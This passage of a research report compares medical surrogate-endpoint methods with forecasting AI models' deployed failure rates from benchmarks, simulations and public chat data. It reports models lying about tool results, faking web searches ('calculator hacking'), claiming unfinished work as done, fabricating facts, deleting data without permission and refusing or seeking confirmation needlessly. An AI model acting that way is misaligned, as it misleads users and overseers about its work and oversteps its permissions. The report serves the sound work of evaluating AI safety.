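In the simplest version, the trial-level R² is the squared correlation between the two effects:

R² = cov(α, β)² / (var(α) × var(β)).

The analysis should allow for sampling error in the estimates of α and β. The fourth step also gives the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on S for which the 95% prediction interval for the effect on Y excludes zero.

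The two kinds of association can differ in strength. In one set of colorectal cancer trials, patients whose tumours shrank lived significantly longer, but a treatment's effect on tumour shrinkage predicted its effect on survival very poorly. One possible reason is that patients with less aggressive cancers both respond better and live longer, whichever drug they receive. If so, doctors could use tumour shrinkage to predict which patients will live longest, but regulators could not use it to decide which drug extends life.

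A trial-level analysis needs many trials, preferably varied ones. Buyse and colleagues had four ovarian cancer trials, which was too few, so they divided the two larger ones by treatment centre to obtain 50 units, some with only two patients. They argue that differences between trials in patients, design and treatment are an advantage, because a relation that stays constant across them deserves more confidence.

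### The colorectal cancer trials

Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer*, applied the method to 20 randomised trials, with overall survival as the true outcome. For early cancer, the surrogate was disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returned or the patient died. For advanced cancer, it was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer progressed or the patient died.

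Each effect was measured as a hazard ratio, which compares the rate of an event in two groups. A hazard ratio of 0.80 for death means patients on the new treatment die at a 20% lower rate than patients on the standard one.

| | Early cancer | Advanced cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 10 | 10 |
| Patients | 10,255 | 3,089 |
| Correlation between surrogate and survival among patients | 0.96 | 0.82 |
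| Correlation between treatment effects across trials | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Trial-level R² (the square of the row above) | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Surrogate threshold effect (hazard ratio) | 0.93 | 0.86 |

For early cancer, the regression line was

log(hazard ratio for death) = 0.02 + 0.97 × log(hazard ratio for recurrence or death).

If a new treatment has a hazard ratio of 0.80 on the surrogate, the line predicts about 0.82 for death. Researchers can confidently predict a survival benefit only if the surrogate hazard ratio is below 0.93. Because a new trial measures that ratio imprecisely, the upper end of the confidence interval, not just the estimate, should be below 0.93.

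The result for advanced cancer is less secure, even though it looks better in the table. One trial with only 150 patients reported extreme benefits on both measures. Without it, the correlation between treatment effects falls from 0.99 to 0.74, the R² falls from 0.98 to 0.55, and the threshold moves from 0.86 to 0.77. When the researchers used a regression less sensitive to extreme trials, the slope fell from 0.81 to 0.45. For a new drug with a hazard ratio of 0.80 on progression, the original line predicts a 14% lower death rate, while the alternative predicts 6%.

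Buyse and colleagues found no fault with the unusual trial and kept it. They concluded that researchers should validate a surrogate with treatments that differ in effectiveness, because the slope is hard to estimate from trials with similar effects. They also warned that using the threshold means assuming the relation will hold for future drugs. The 20 trials had tested conventional chemotherapy, and newer antibody drugs act on cancer differently.

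### A treatment that improved the surrogate and killed patients

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Those who have more of them are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing the extra beats saved lives. It included only patients whose extra beats had decreased on one of the drugs, so the treatment had already succeeded on the surrogate measure, the number of extra beats.

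Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased the death rate. According to Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) died within an average of 10 months, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on a placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) puts the risk of death from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, at 3.6 times that on placebo.

Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves the surrogate but harms the patient. This can happen even if the surrogate predicts the outcome well among untreated patients. A damaged heart may cause both extra beats and early death, and suppressing the beats then does nothing about the damage. A drug may also cause harm that does not act through the surrogate. Similarly, a benchmark score and a model's behaviour share a common cause.

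Many surrogates do predict whether a drug will help patients. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, give the example of the leukaemia drug imatinib. US regulators approved it early because it improved blood measurements, and later studies confirmed that it extended survival. Other drugs improve the surrogate without helping patients, as when the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab reduced plaque in the brain but did not improve patients' outcomes.

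Evidence of harm can also be generalized too far. The 2026 review of flecainide argues that doctors have applied the arrhythmia trial's result to many kinds of heart disease without direct evidence, although the trial enrolled only high-risk patients who had recently had a heart attack.

### How much change would reverse the prediction

Most methods for predicting a treatment effect from a surrogate assume that the relation between surrogate and outcome is the same in the new study as in the old one. In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) ask how much that relation would have to change for an apparently helpful treatment to be harmful.

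The method uses an old study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and a new one that measured only the surrogate. From the old study, it estimates one curve for treated patients and one for untreated patients, each giving the average outcome at every value of the surrogate. It then generates hundreds of random variations of these curves, applies them to the surrogate values in the new study, and calculates the treatment effect on the outcome each time. The share of these effects that are negative is called the "resilience probability". The name is confusing, because a high value means harm is more likely.

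In a simplified example of the calculation, higher values are better and the average outcome is twice the surrogate in both groups. In the new study, the surrogate averages 5.5 with treatment and 5 without, so the old relation predicts outcomes of 11 and 10, a benefit of 1. If each group's line shifts up or down independently by a random amount with an SD of 0.5, the benefit has an SD of 0.71 and is negative in about 8% of cases. If the shifts have an SD of 1, it is negative in about 24%.

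Hsiao and colleagues define two further measures. The resilience bound is a low percentile of the simulated effects, such as the 10th. In the example, it is about 0.09 for the smaller movement and −0.81 for the larger one. The resilience set is every amount of movement that keeps the bound at or above zero, which in the example means any SD up to about 0.55. An analyst can then ask whether a larger change is plausible, but can't tell from the data of a single old study, and so has to choose how much the curves may vary.

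Hsiao and Parast removed that choice by estimating the variation from several earlier studies. They tested the method on a schizophrenia trial that compared two drugs, treating each psychiatrist's patients as a separate study. The surrogate was an 18-item symptom scale and the outcome a 30-item one. They left out the outcomes for two psychiatrists' patients, then estimated the probability of harm in each group. It was 0.15 for the group that had shown the paradox and 0.02 for the group that had benefited on both scales. The standard errors were 0.345 and 0.308, so the two estimates are statistically indistinguishable, although Hsiao and Parast regard them as evidence that the method can tell such cases apart.

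Their simulations also include a case where the treatment effect can reverse just because surrogate values shift. Suppose the average outcome is 2S without treatment and S + 3.5 with it, where S is the surrogate. If S averages 3 without treatment and 4 with it, the outcomes are 6 and 7.5, so the treatment helps. If S instead averages 4.75 and 5.25, the outcomes are 9.5 and 8.75, so the treatment does harm. Each group's formula is the same in both cases, but the two formulas differ from each other, which violates Prentice's fourth condition. A surrogate can therefore mislead about the effect of treatment even when its relation to the outcome is stable within each group.

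Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, address uncertainty about how a patient's results with and without a treatment are related. Trial data cannot settle this, because nobody can observe both results in the same patient. The method considers a range of possible relations and rates the surrogate by the worst one. If the data are compatible with the surrogate and the outcome moving in opposite directions, the rating shrinks towards zero. When Liu and colleagues apply a surrogate to a new population, they assume that only the mix of patients has changed. Hsiao and colleagues relax that assumption, so the two approaches protect against different errors.

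### What a benchmark study would have to show

In the medical analogy, a model is like a patient, and a change to the model, such as a new filter or system prompt, is like a treatment. If models with higher scores behave better in use, that is evidence of individual-level surrogacy. This evidence can help a buyer choose between existing models, but it does not show that a change that raises a model's score will improve its behaviour.

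In the invented figures for consumer chat, each extra point on the benchmark went with 10 fewer failures per 100,000 conversations. If a developer adds a filter that blocks requests worded like those in the benchmark, and the score rises from 90 to 95, the line across models predicts that failures will fall from 100 to 50. But if real users word their requests differently, failures will stay at 100. If users also respond to refusals by disguising what they want, the model may miss more warning signs, and failures could rise. Training that raises a safety score should be checked for the same problems.

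To estimate a trial-level R² for a benchmark, researchers would need a collection of such changes and the effect of each on both the score and the failure rate. They could then calculate the smallest improvement in the score that would predict fewer failures with confidence. The answer could be fragile even with ten changes, as the result for advanced colorectal cancer was with ten trials.

Benchmark researchers have no comparable collection of independent trials. Companies rarely publish failure rates from real use, and many models share training data and methods, so their results are less independent. The interventions also vary more, because developers may change a model's training data, instructions and filters all at once, while most of the colorectal trials tested related drugs against the same disease. Harmful answers are also harder to count than deaths. A language model may be out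 of date within a year, which makes it harder to pool studies from five decades, as personnel psychologists could.

Unlike medical researchers, developers can give the same prompt to a model before and after a change and observe both results, which Liu and colleagues have to treat as partly unknown. This works best for single answers, because a different first answer can change what the user says next. For longer conversations, a company could randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare failure rates. Ten such experiments with different kinds of change would match the number of trials behind the early colorectal result, but if they all came from one company, they would still provide little evidence about other developers' models.

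## Predicted and observed failure rates in ChatGPT

In June 2026, OpenAI published how often its models showed 20 kinds of failure in real ChatGPT conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared the observed rates with forecasts from tests of the same models. A companion study repeated the tests with public conversations. The two studies are the most direct evidence so far on how well test results predict behaviour in deployment.

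### How deployment simulation works

Most safety benchmarks use prompts that someone wrote or selected because models find them difficult. Deployment simulation uses a random sample of what people actually typed. To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour from conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2, the researchers followed five steps:

1. Sample recent conversations with GPT-5.2, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
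2. Let GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
4. Grade each reply for every tracked kind of failure, and freeze the resulting failure rates as the forecast.
5. After release, grade a sample of GPT-5.4's real replies in the same way, and compare the rates with the forecast.

Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades only the last reply, so the simulation does not cover how the user would have reacted. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

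Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. Eleven of the 20 categories cover forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violence. The other nine mostly cover dishonest or evasive conduct, such as inventing tool results. One of these is "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that a simulation would have revealed it before release.

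They compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One assumes each failure rate will be the same as the previous model's. The other uses Challenging Prompts, a benchmark of hard production prompts from OpenAI's system cards. It covers nine of the forbidden-content categories.

In the notation of the earlier sections, the simulated failure rate is S, the rate after release is Y, and each release is an environment. The forecast is that Y will equal S, so there is no line to fit.

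### Whether failures became more or less common

Nine categories and three changes of model give 27 cases for testing whether simulation and the Challenging Prompts benchmark correctly predict a rise or fall in failures. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 20 of the 27 cases (74%), and Challenging Prompts in 16 (59%). In the 13 cases where the actual failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation was correct in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

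The gap between the simulation's 92% and the benchmark's 54% comes from five cases, three of which concern extremism. Every model passed all of the benchmark's extremism prompts, so the benchmark predicted no change. These predictions were counted as wrong because the actual rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5 to 2.0, 0.8 and then 4.6 for its successors. It is reasonable to count these cases against the benchmark, since a test that every model passes cannot predict such changes. But a rate of 2.0 is only about four replies in a sample of 200,000, so the simulation may have been right partly by luck. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in nine of 10 cases and the benchmark in seven.

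### A benchmark line fitted to earlier models

Williams and colleagues also used Challenging Prompts to forecast failure rates in production. For each category, they plotted the production failure rates of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 against the models' benchmark failure rates on logarithmic scales and fitted a straight line. They then used the line to forecast GPT-5.4's production rate from its benchmark result. This resembles the last step of the invariance test, but it leaves out a generation of models instead of a context.

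The forecasts for self-harm and violence were close. For self-harm, the line predicted 4.5 failures per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 3.7. For non-violent wrongdoing, such as helping with fraud, GPT-5.4's failure rate on the benchmark fell to 0.0%, so the line predicted only 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 11.4, only slightly below GPT-5.2's 13.2.

For sexual content, the line sloped the wrong way. Among the three older models, those that failed the benchmark more often failed less often in ChatGPT:

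| Model | Benchmark failures (%) | Failures in ChatGPT per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.9 | 88.7 |
| GPT-5 | 5.4 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.6 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.4, forecast from the line | 6.7 | 53.9 |
| GPT-5.4, observed | 6.7 | 110.2 |

The line for violent wrongdoing also sloped the wrong way. Three models are far too few to tell whether the relation changed or the original line was mostly noise. Either way, a developer who had relied on these lines would have expected half as much forbidden sexual content as users received.

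### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Simulation did better than the benchmark lines in six of the nine categories. The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts across all 20 categories, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
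| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast that lying about tools would triple was accurate, and neither simpler method could have produced it. Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the observed rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all releases.

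All five of the larger errors for GPT-5.4 were underestimates. The largest was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast. Across the 11 kinds of forbidden content, the forecasts totalled about 222 failures per 100,000 replies, but the observed rates totalled about 312. A company that used the forecasts to decide whether GPT-5.4 was safe enough would have been too optimistic.

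Williams and colleagues had registered their hypotheses and statistical tests in advance. Their main hypothesis was that simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's failure rates better than repeating GPT-5.2's rates would. The data did not support it. They scored each forecast by

loss = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)],

where p is the forecast rate and q the observed rate. Lower is better, and errors on common failures usually count for more than errors on rare ones. Simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (one-sided p = 0.66). Its large advantage on lying about tools almost exactly offset its large disadvantage on fabricated facts. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

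Simulation had a smaller error than the previous rates in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Selecting categories by how much their rates changed favours simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in each of the 11. Nobody knows before release which categories will change this much.

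The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulator more realistic and registered a second set on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The figures above come from the second set and reflect corrections to two errors in the comparison data. The first set was not significantly better than either simpler method (p = 0.64 against the previous rates and 0.13 against the benchmark).

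### Why pooling categories gives a high correlation

Across 60 pairs of failure category and model release, the forecast and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most of this correlation arises because some failures are far more common than others, so it is not strong evidence that the simulation distinguishes safer models from less safe ones.

Suppose the average rates of different kinds of failure vary with a standard deviation of 1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so that most lie within a range of four orders of magnitude. Within each category, models differ with a standard deviation of 0.3, a factor of two. Now suppose the forecasts get each category's average right but are unrelated to the differences between models. If B is the variance between categories and W the variance within them, the pooled correlation is

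r = B / (B + W) = 1 / (1 + 0.09) = 0.92.

Such forecasts would be useless for choosing between two models, yet their correlation would be as high as the one OpenAI reported.

In the published rates for GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the forecasts correlate with the observed rates at 0.88. GPT-5.2's rates, which include no data on GPT-5.4's behaviour, correlate with GPT-5.4's observed rates at 0.87.

Williams and colleagues list forecasts and outcomes for all three releases in nine categories. The correlation across these 27 pairs is 0.89. Subtracting each category's average from its log rates leaves only the differences between models, and the correlation is then −0.05. In violent wrongdoing, an extreme case, the forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were 14.3, 6.2 and 15.9, while the observed rates were 19.7, 24.9 and 15.9, exactly reversing the predicted order. Three models per category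 are too few to show that the true correlation within categories is zero, but the pooled correlation is not evidence that it is high.

The simulation predicts the direction of change in 20 of 27 cases, even though its forecasts order the models badly, because the researchers compare the new model's simulated rate with the old model's, and any error common to both simulations cancels. For these 27 cases, the forecast and actual changes correlate at about 0.6 on a logarithmic scale. That is much better than −0.05, though the cases overlap because each middle release appears in two comparisons. OpenAI compared two simulations in this way in its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 to remove some of the effects of an unrealistic simulator.

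### Errors from the simulator and from new conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the simulator differs from the real ChatGPT, or because people write different things after the release. Williams and colleagues separated these by also running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The ratio of the observed rate to the forecast is then the product of two ratios:

- the observed rate divided by the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations, which measures the simulator's error
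- the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations divided by the simulated rate on GPT-5.2's, which measures the effect of the change in conversations.

If the simulator halves a failure rate and the older conversations double it, the two errors cancel and the forecast will be exactly right, but only by coincidence.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulator. With a perfect simulator, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, so the simulator must have contributed a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the production system, which they have since corrected. Tools are harder to reproduce because web search results change from day to day.

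The most direct evidence on invariance is the effect of the change in conversations, measured by running the same model in the same simulator on what users wrote in two different periods. This effect was a factor of 2.5 or less, which is encouraging, but the periods were only weeks apart and the product was the same. Failure rates also varied over time within a single release. In the median category, they varied more within a release than between releases, although OpenAI's updates to ChatGPT's instructions may explain part of this. The researchers conclude that forecasts may improve if they use only the most recent conversations.

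### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside auditors have no access to ChatGPT's conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to older OpenAI models to people who agreed to share what they wrote. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 of these conversations. They then compared the failure rates in 19 categories with those in ChatGPT.

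This setup is closer to an ordinary benchmark than the simulations with private data are, because every model answers the same fixed set of prompts. The prompts are two or three years older than the behaviour they are meant to predict. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and in 3% the user wrote only a greeting.

The WildChat rates and the production rates correlated at 0.65. This figure has the same weakness as the 0.91 figure, because the categories span four orders of magnitude. Even so, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a very common failure from a very rare one, but not to set a safety margin. Williams and colleagues also compared the two data sources directly for three of the models, and found that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and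 1.75 with recent private conversations.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the models within each category, first by failure rate on WildChat and then by failure rate in ChatGPT, which avoids the pooling problem. The average rank correlation across 18 categories was 0.57, which is very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.00002). Williams and colleagues found that WildChat identified the better of two GPT-5 models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are better evidence than the pooled correlations that a fixed set of prompts can reveal differences between models, but they also show that it will often get the order wrong.

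Prediction errors were much larger for failures closely tied to agentic use, in which a model works through a task with tools. Sheahan and Carroll identified six such categories, including lying about tools, claiming to have finished work, and calculator hacking. Errors in these six were about 37 times larger than in the rest. A few extreme ratios probably explain that figure, because the average error across all eight misalignment categories, including these six, was only a factor of 3.6. A second measure, which allows for chance in small counts, also showed significantly larger errors for the agentic categories.

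So the relation between WildChat rates and production rates varies by kind of failure. An auditor who had checked the forecasts only on harassment and hate would have badly underestimated the errors on lying about tools. But some agentic failures do appear in old conversations. GPT-5.1's rate of calculator hacking was similar on WildChat and in ChatGPT.

Auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, probably because the grader could no longer see what the model was unsure about.

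### Agreement between WildChat and Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. They had each model answer 10,000 prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned behaviour, without giving it a list of failures to look for. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that conducts long invented conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deception or resistance to oversight. For these 11 models, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

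This is surprising, because most WildChat conversations are short and ordinary. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. Models that behave well in everyday conversations may also behave well when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on everyday faults, such as inventing facts or refusing too readily. In that case, we can learn little from the agreement about rare and serious misbehaviour.

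The comparison includes no production data for the other companies' models, so neither explanation concerns behaviour in deployment. Including a wide range of models can also produce a high correlation, as it did when Perlitz and colleagues compared benchmarks. Newer models tended to do better on both tests, so much of the agreement could come from progress over time. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured other OpenAI models. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also from OpenAI.

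### Coding agents

A simulation of a coding agent has to include the files and services that the agent would use. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. They gave this second model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier responses and read-only access to some services.

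The test used about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of each task and had to identify the real one. It mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI has since compared one such forecast with actual use. Its simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol predicted more severe unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, than for GPT-5.5. When staff began to use the new model, OpenAI observed increases of similar size. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated 54,218 tasks and flagged 34 severe actions, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. OpenAI describes these results as a signal about risk within the company, not a direct measure of safety for customers, whose work differs from that of its staff.

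### How much of the invariance question this answers

The ChatGPT studies only partly test whether a benchmark predicts deployment behaviour equally well in every context. Each release added one model and changed the conversations at the same time, so researchers cannot fit a separate line across several models in each context. WildChat supplies one test result for each of five models, but all the outcomes come from ChatGPT. Nobody has yet compared the relation between test results and outcomes in ChatGPT with the same relation in another product, such as an email agent or another company's chatbot.

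The forecasts would also fail a strict equivalence test. Only seven of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were within drug regulators' limits of 0.80 to 1.25 times the observed rate, even before allowing for uncertainty. A looser margin may be reasonable for a failure that occurs a few times in 100,000 replies.

Williams and colleagues excluded much of OpenAI's business from the sample: corporate accounts, software that other companies build on OpenAI's models, the coding product Codex, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. They also excluded users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and who may have more sensitive conversations than average. The method also cannot measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

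Using the same grader for the forecast and the outcome makes the two comparable, but it can also hide the grader's errors. If the grader misses half of all harassment in both samples, a forecast can match the measured rate perfectly while the true rate is twice as high. If it wrongly flags 100 of every 100,000 harmless replies in some category, both rates will be around 100 per 100,000 even for a model that never fails. Such false alarms may already affect the rates for fabricated facts. OpenAI acknowledges that its grader is less precise for that category, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) suggests that removing personal details from conversations may cause false alarms.

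Models seldom recognize the simulations as tests, which is a clear advantage over most benchmarks. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all traditional evaluations.

The method still has a short track record. In April 2026, OpenAI forecast that about 56 in every 100,000 of GPT-5.5's replies would potentially violate its harassment policy, before any other safeguards took effect. OpenAI called the procedure experimental and warned that its biases were sometimes significant. By July, OpenAI had changed the simulator so much that it could no longer check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly.

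## What changes when the scaffold, format or scorer changes

Rerunning a benchmark on the same models under different conditions is much easier than collecting data on real use. In 2025 and 2026, several teams changed the software around the models, the question format or the scoring method, and compared the resulting scores (S) for each model. None of them measured a deployment outcome (Y).

Such experiments cannot show whether the relation between S and Y is invariant. In the shop assistant example, the scores changed but the relation held. But if two versions of a test rank two models in opposite orders, at most one version can match their order in a given deployment. A forecaster also cannot apply a line fitted to one version's scores to the other version's scores without first learning how to convert between them.

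### Six models in four configurations

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four benchmarks. The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The benchmarks cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and refusal, where a model should turn down harmful requests but not harmless ones. All except the refusal benchmark use multiple-choice questions. The models answered the questions in four configurations:

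- direct, with no scaffold
- ReAct, a loop in which the model reasons, may call a simple tool such as a calculator, and reads the result
- multi-agent, in which a second copy of the model criticises the answer and the first copy may revise it
- map-reduce, in which the model splits the question into parts, separate calls answer the parts, and a final call combines the answers.

In an analysis of 60,112 answers, models answered safely 75.9% of the time without a scaffold, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold met the equivalence margin of 2 percentage points that Gringras had set in advance. The 7.3-point drop under map-reduce means about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

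ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold changed scores more on some benchmarks than they did on average. The multi-agent scaffold lowered scores on the bias benchmark by 7.6 points and raised them on the truthfulness benchmark by 4.1. ReAct lowered scores on the refusal benchmark by 5.2. Only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark were equivalent to direct testing within 2 points.

The wording of a scaffold's instructions can matter more than its structure. In a further experiment, the models answered 300 bias questions through chains that always made four calls. Accuracy changed by less than 4 points when the instructions to check for bias were minimal, but fell by 2.3 points (Opus) to 22.0 points (Mistral Large 2) when they were aggressive. Most of the loss came on questions where the passage contained the answer, and the models more often replied that it did not. Two companies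 that both use a critic could therefore see quite different changes, depending on how they word its instructions.

These scaffolds are simpler than most commercial ones. ReAct had no web search, and the models used a tool in only about a quarter of ReAct runs, so the small average change is weak evidence about agents that browse and act. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) found that attacks which mostly failed against some models became much more effective once those models ran inside a scientific research agent. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus, one of the models under test. Leaving Opus out reduces the map-reduce effect from 7.3 to 5.6 points.

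### Multiple choice and open answers

Part of the map-reduce drop probably occurs because the calls that answered parts of a multiple-choice question usually did not receive the answer options. Gringras reran 200 bias and truthfulness questions with the options attached to every call. Opus had given 189 safe answers without a scaffold and 157 under map-reduce, and gave 186 in the rerun. DeepSeek V3.2 had fallen from 162 to 101 and rose to 141. Llama 4 had fallen from 158 to 143 and did not recover. The new prompts also told the models to consider the options, which may explain some of the recovery.

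People who use a map-reduce system at work rarely ask it multiple-choice questions, so any part of the drop that came from missing answer options is not evidence that they would get worse answers.

Gringras also compared the two formats without splitting up the questions. Five models answered matched questions with and without answer options. Removing the options raised scores by 4.8 points for bias, 5.7 for truthfulness and 19.6 for sycophancy, but lowered them by 9.2 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A program read off the chosen option in the multiple-choice version, while an AI judge marked the open answers, so the gaps combine the effects of format and scoring method.

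On sycophancy, switching from multiple choice to open answers raised GPT-5.2's score by 2.9 points and Opus's by 32.9. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus on multiple choice (57.1% to 42.1%), but Opus did better on open answers (75.0% to 60.0%). Open answers look more like a conversation, which is a reason to trust that format more, but only data from real conversations could settle which ranking is right.

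### Why an interaction is worse than a uniform shift

If a scaffold changes every model's score by the same amount, a developer can measure the change in one model and apply it to all the others. When the change depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction, a correction learned from one model can make the forecast for another worse.

To see the difference, write the change in model i's score as c + dᵢ, where c is the average change and the dᵢ average zero. If a forecaster assumes that each score will stay the same, the errors are these changes, and

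mean squared error = c² + variance of the dᵢ.

Learning the average change removes c² but leaves the variance. A uniform shift consists only of c², whereas the sycophancy results under map-reduce consist almost entirely of variance. The table gives the percentage of answers that resisted sycophancy for the five models with usable data. The typical error in its last row is the square root of the variance of the dᵢ.

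| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 |
| Average change from direct | | +0.3 | +2.2 | +0.5 |
| Typical error after correcting for the average change | | 3.3 | 1.7 | 11.5 |

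Map-reduce hardly changed the average score, but Opus lost 16.8 points and fell from first place to third, while Llama 4 gained 18.8 points, rising from 11.0% to 29.8%. A developer who assumed Llama 4 would drop as much as Opus would have forecast an impossible score of −5.8%.

The same figures can show how the predictive relation changes if we treat the direct score as S and the score inside a scaffold as a stand-in for Y. The slope across the five models is 0.97 for ReAct, 0.93 for the multi-agent scaffold and 0.20 for map-reduce. A 10-point lead in the direct test therefore predicts a lead of about 9 points in the multi-agent scaffold but only 2 under map-reduce. With five models, the 95% interval for the map-reduce slope is wide, from about −0.5 to just under 1.

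An interaction that follows a pattern harms prediction less, because a forecaster can fit a new line to predict map-reduce scores from direct scores. Here the model with the highest direct score lost the most, and the one with the lowest gained the most. But the new line's typical error is 5.3 points, hardly better than the 5.9 points from guessing the average map-reduce score for every model. Recalibration would therefore make the forecasts more accurate mainly by ignoring the direct score.

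Assuming normally distributed changes, the 95% prediction interval for the change in a sixth model runs from about −4 to +8 points with the multi-agent scaffold, and from −39 to +40 under map-reduce. The map-reduce interval is too wide to be useful, so the developer would have to test the new model inside map-reduce, which takes little time with a benchmark. If the effect of map-reduce on real behaviour also varied this much between models, the developer would need deployment data for each model, and those data would make the forecast unnecessary.

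### Rankings that survived a new scaffold

Changing the scaffold seems to shift agents' scores more uniformly on capability benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used published results from eight such benchmarks and 33 scaffolds to predict an agent's score on a whole benchmark from its results on some of the tasks. When the training data left out only that agent, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.95, and the predictions explained 90% of the variance in scores. When the training data left out every agent with the same scaffold, the rank correlation was still 0.92, but the variance explained fell to 65%.

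On one web-browsing benchmark, predicted scores for new scaffolds were less accurate than guessing the average, even though the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. This resembles the invented email agent example, where the models stayed in the same order but the forecasts of their failure rates were wrong.

The prediction task was easier than forecasting deployment behaviour from a safety benchmark. Ndzomga predicted each benchmark's score from a subset of its own tasks, which each new agent attempted inside the new scaffold. In a safety forecast, the tasks usually change as well as the scaffold. The figures also come from the best task-selection method for each benchmark. Averaged over all methods, the rank correlation for new scaffolds was 0.87 and the share of variance explained was 50%.

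### What a reliability of 0.251 means

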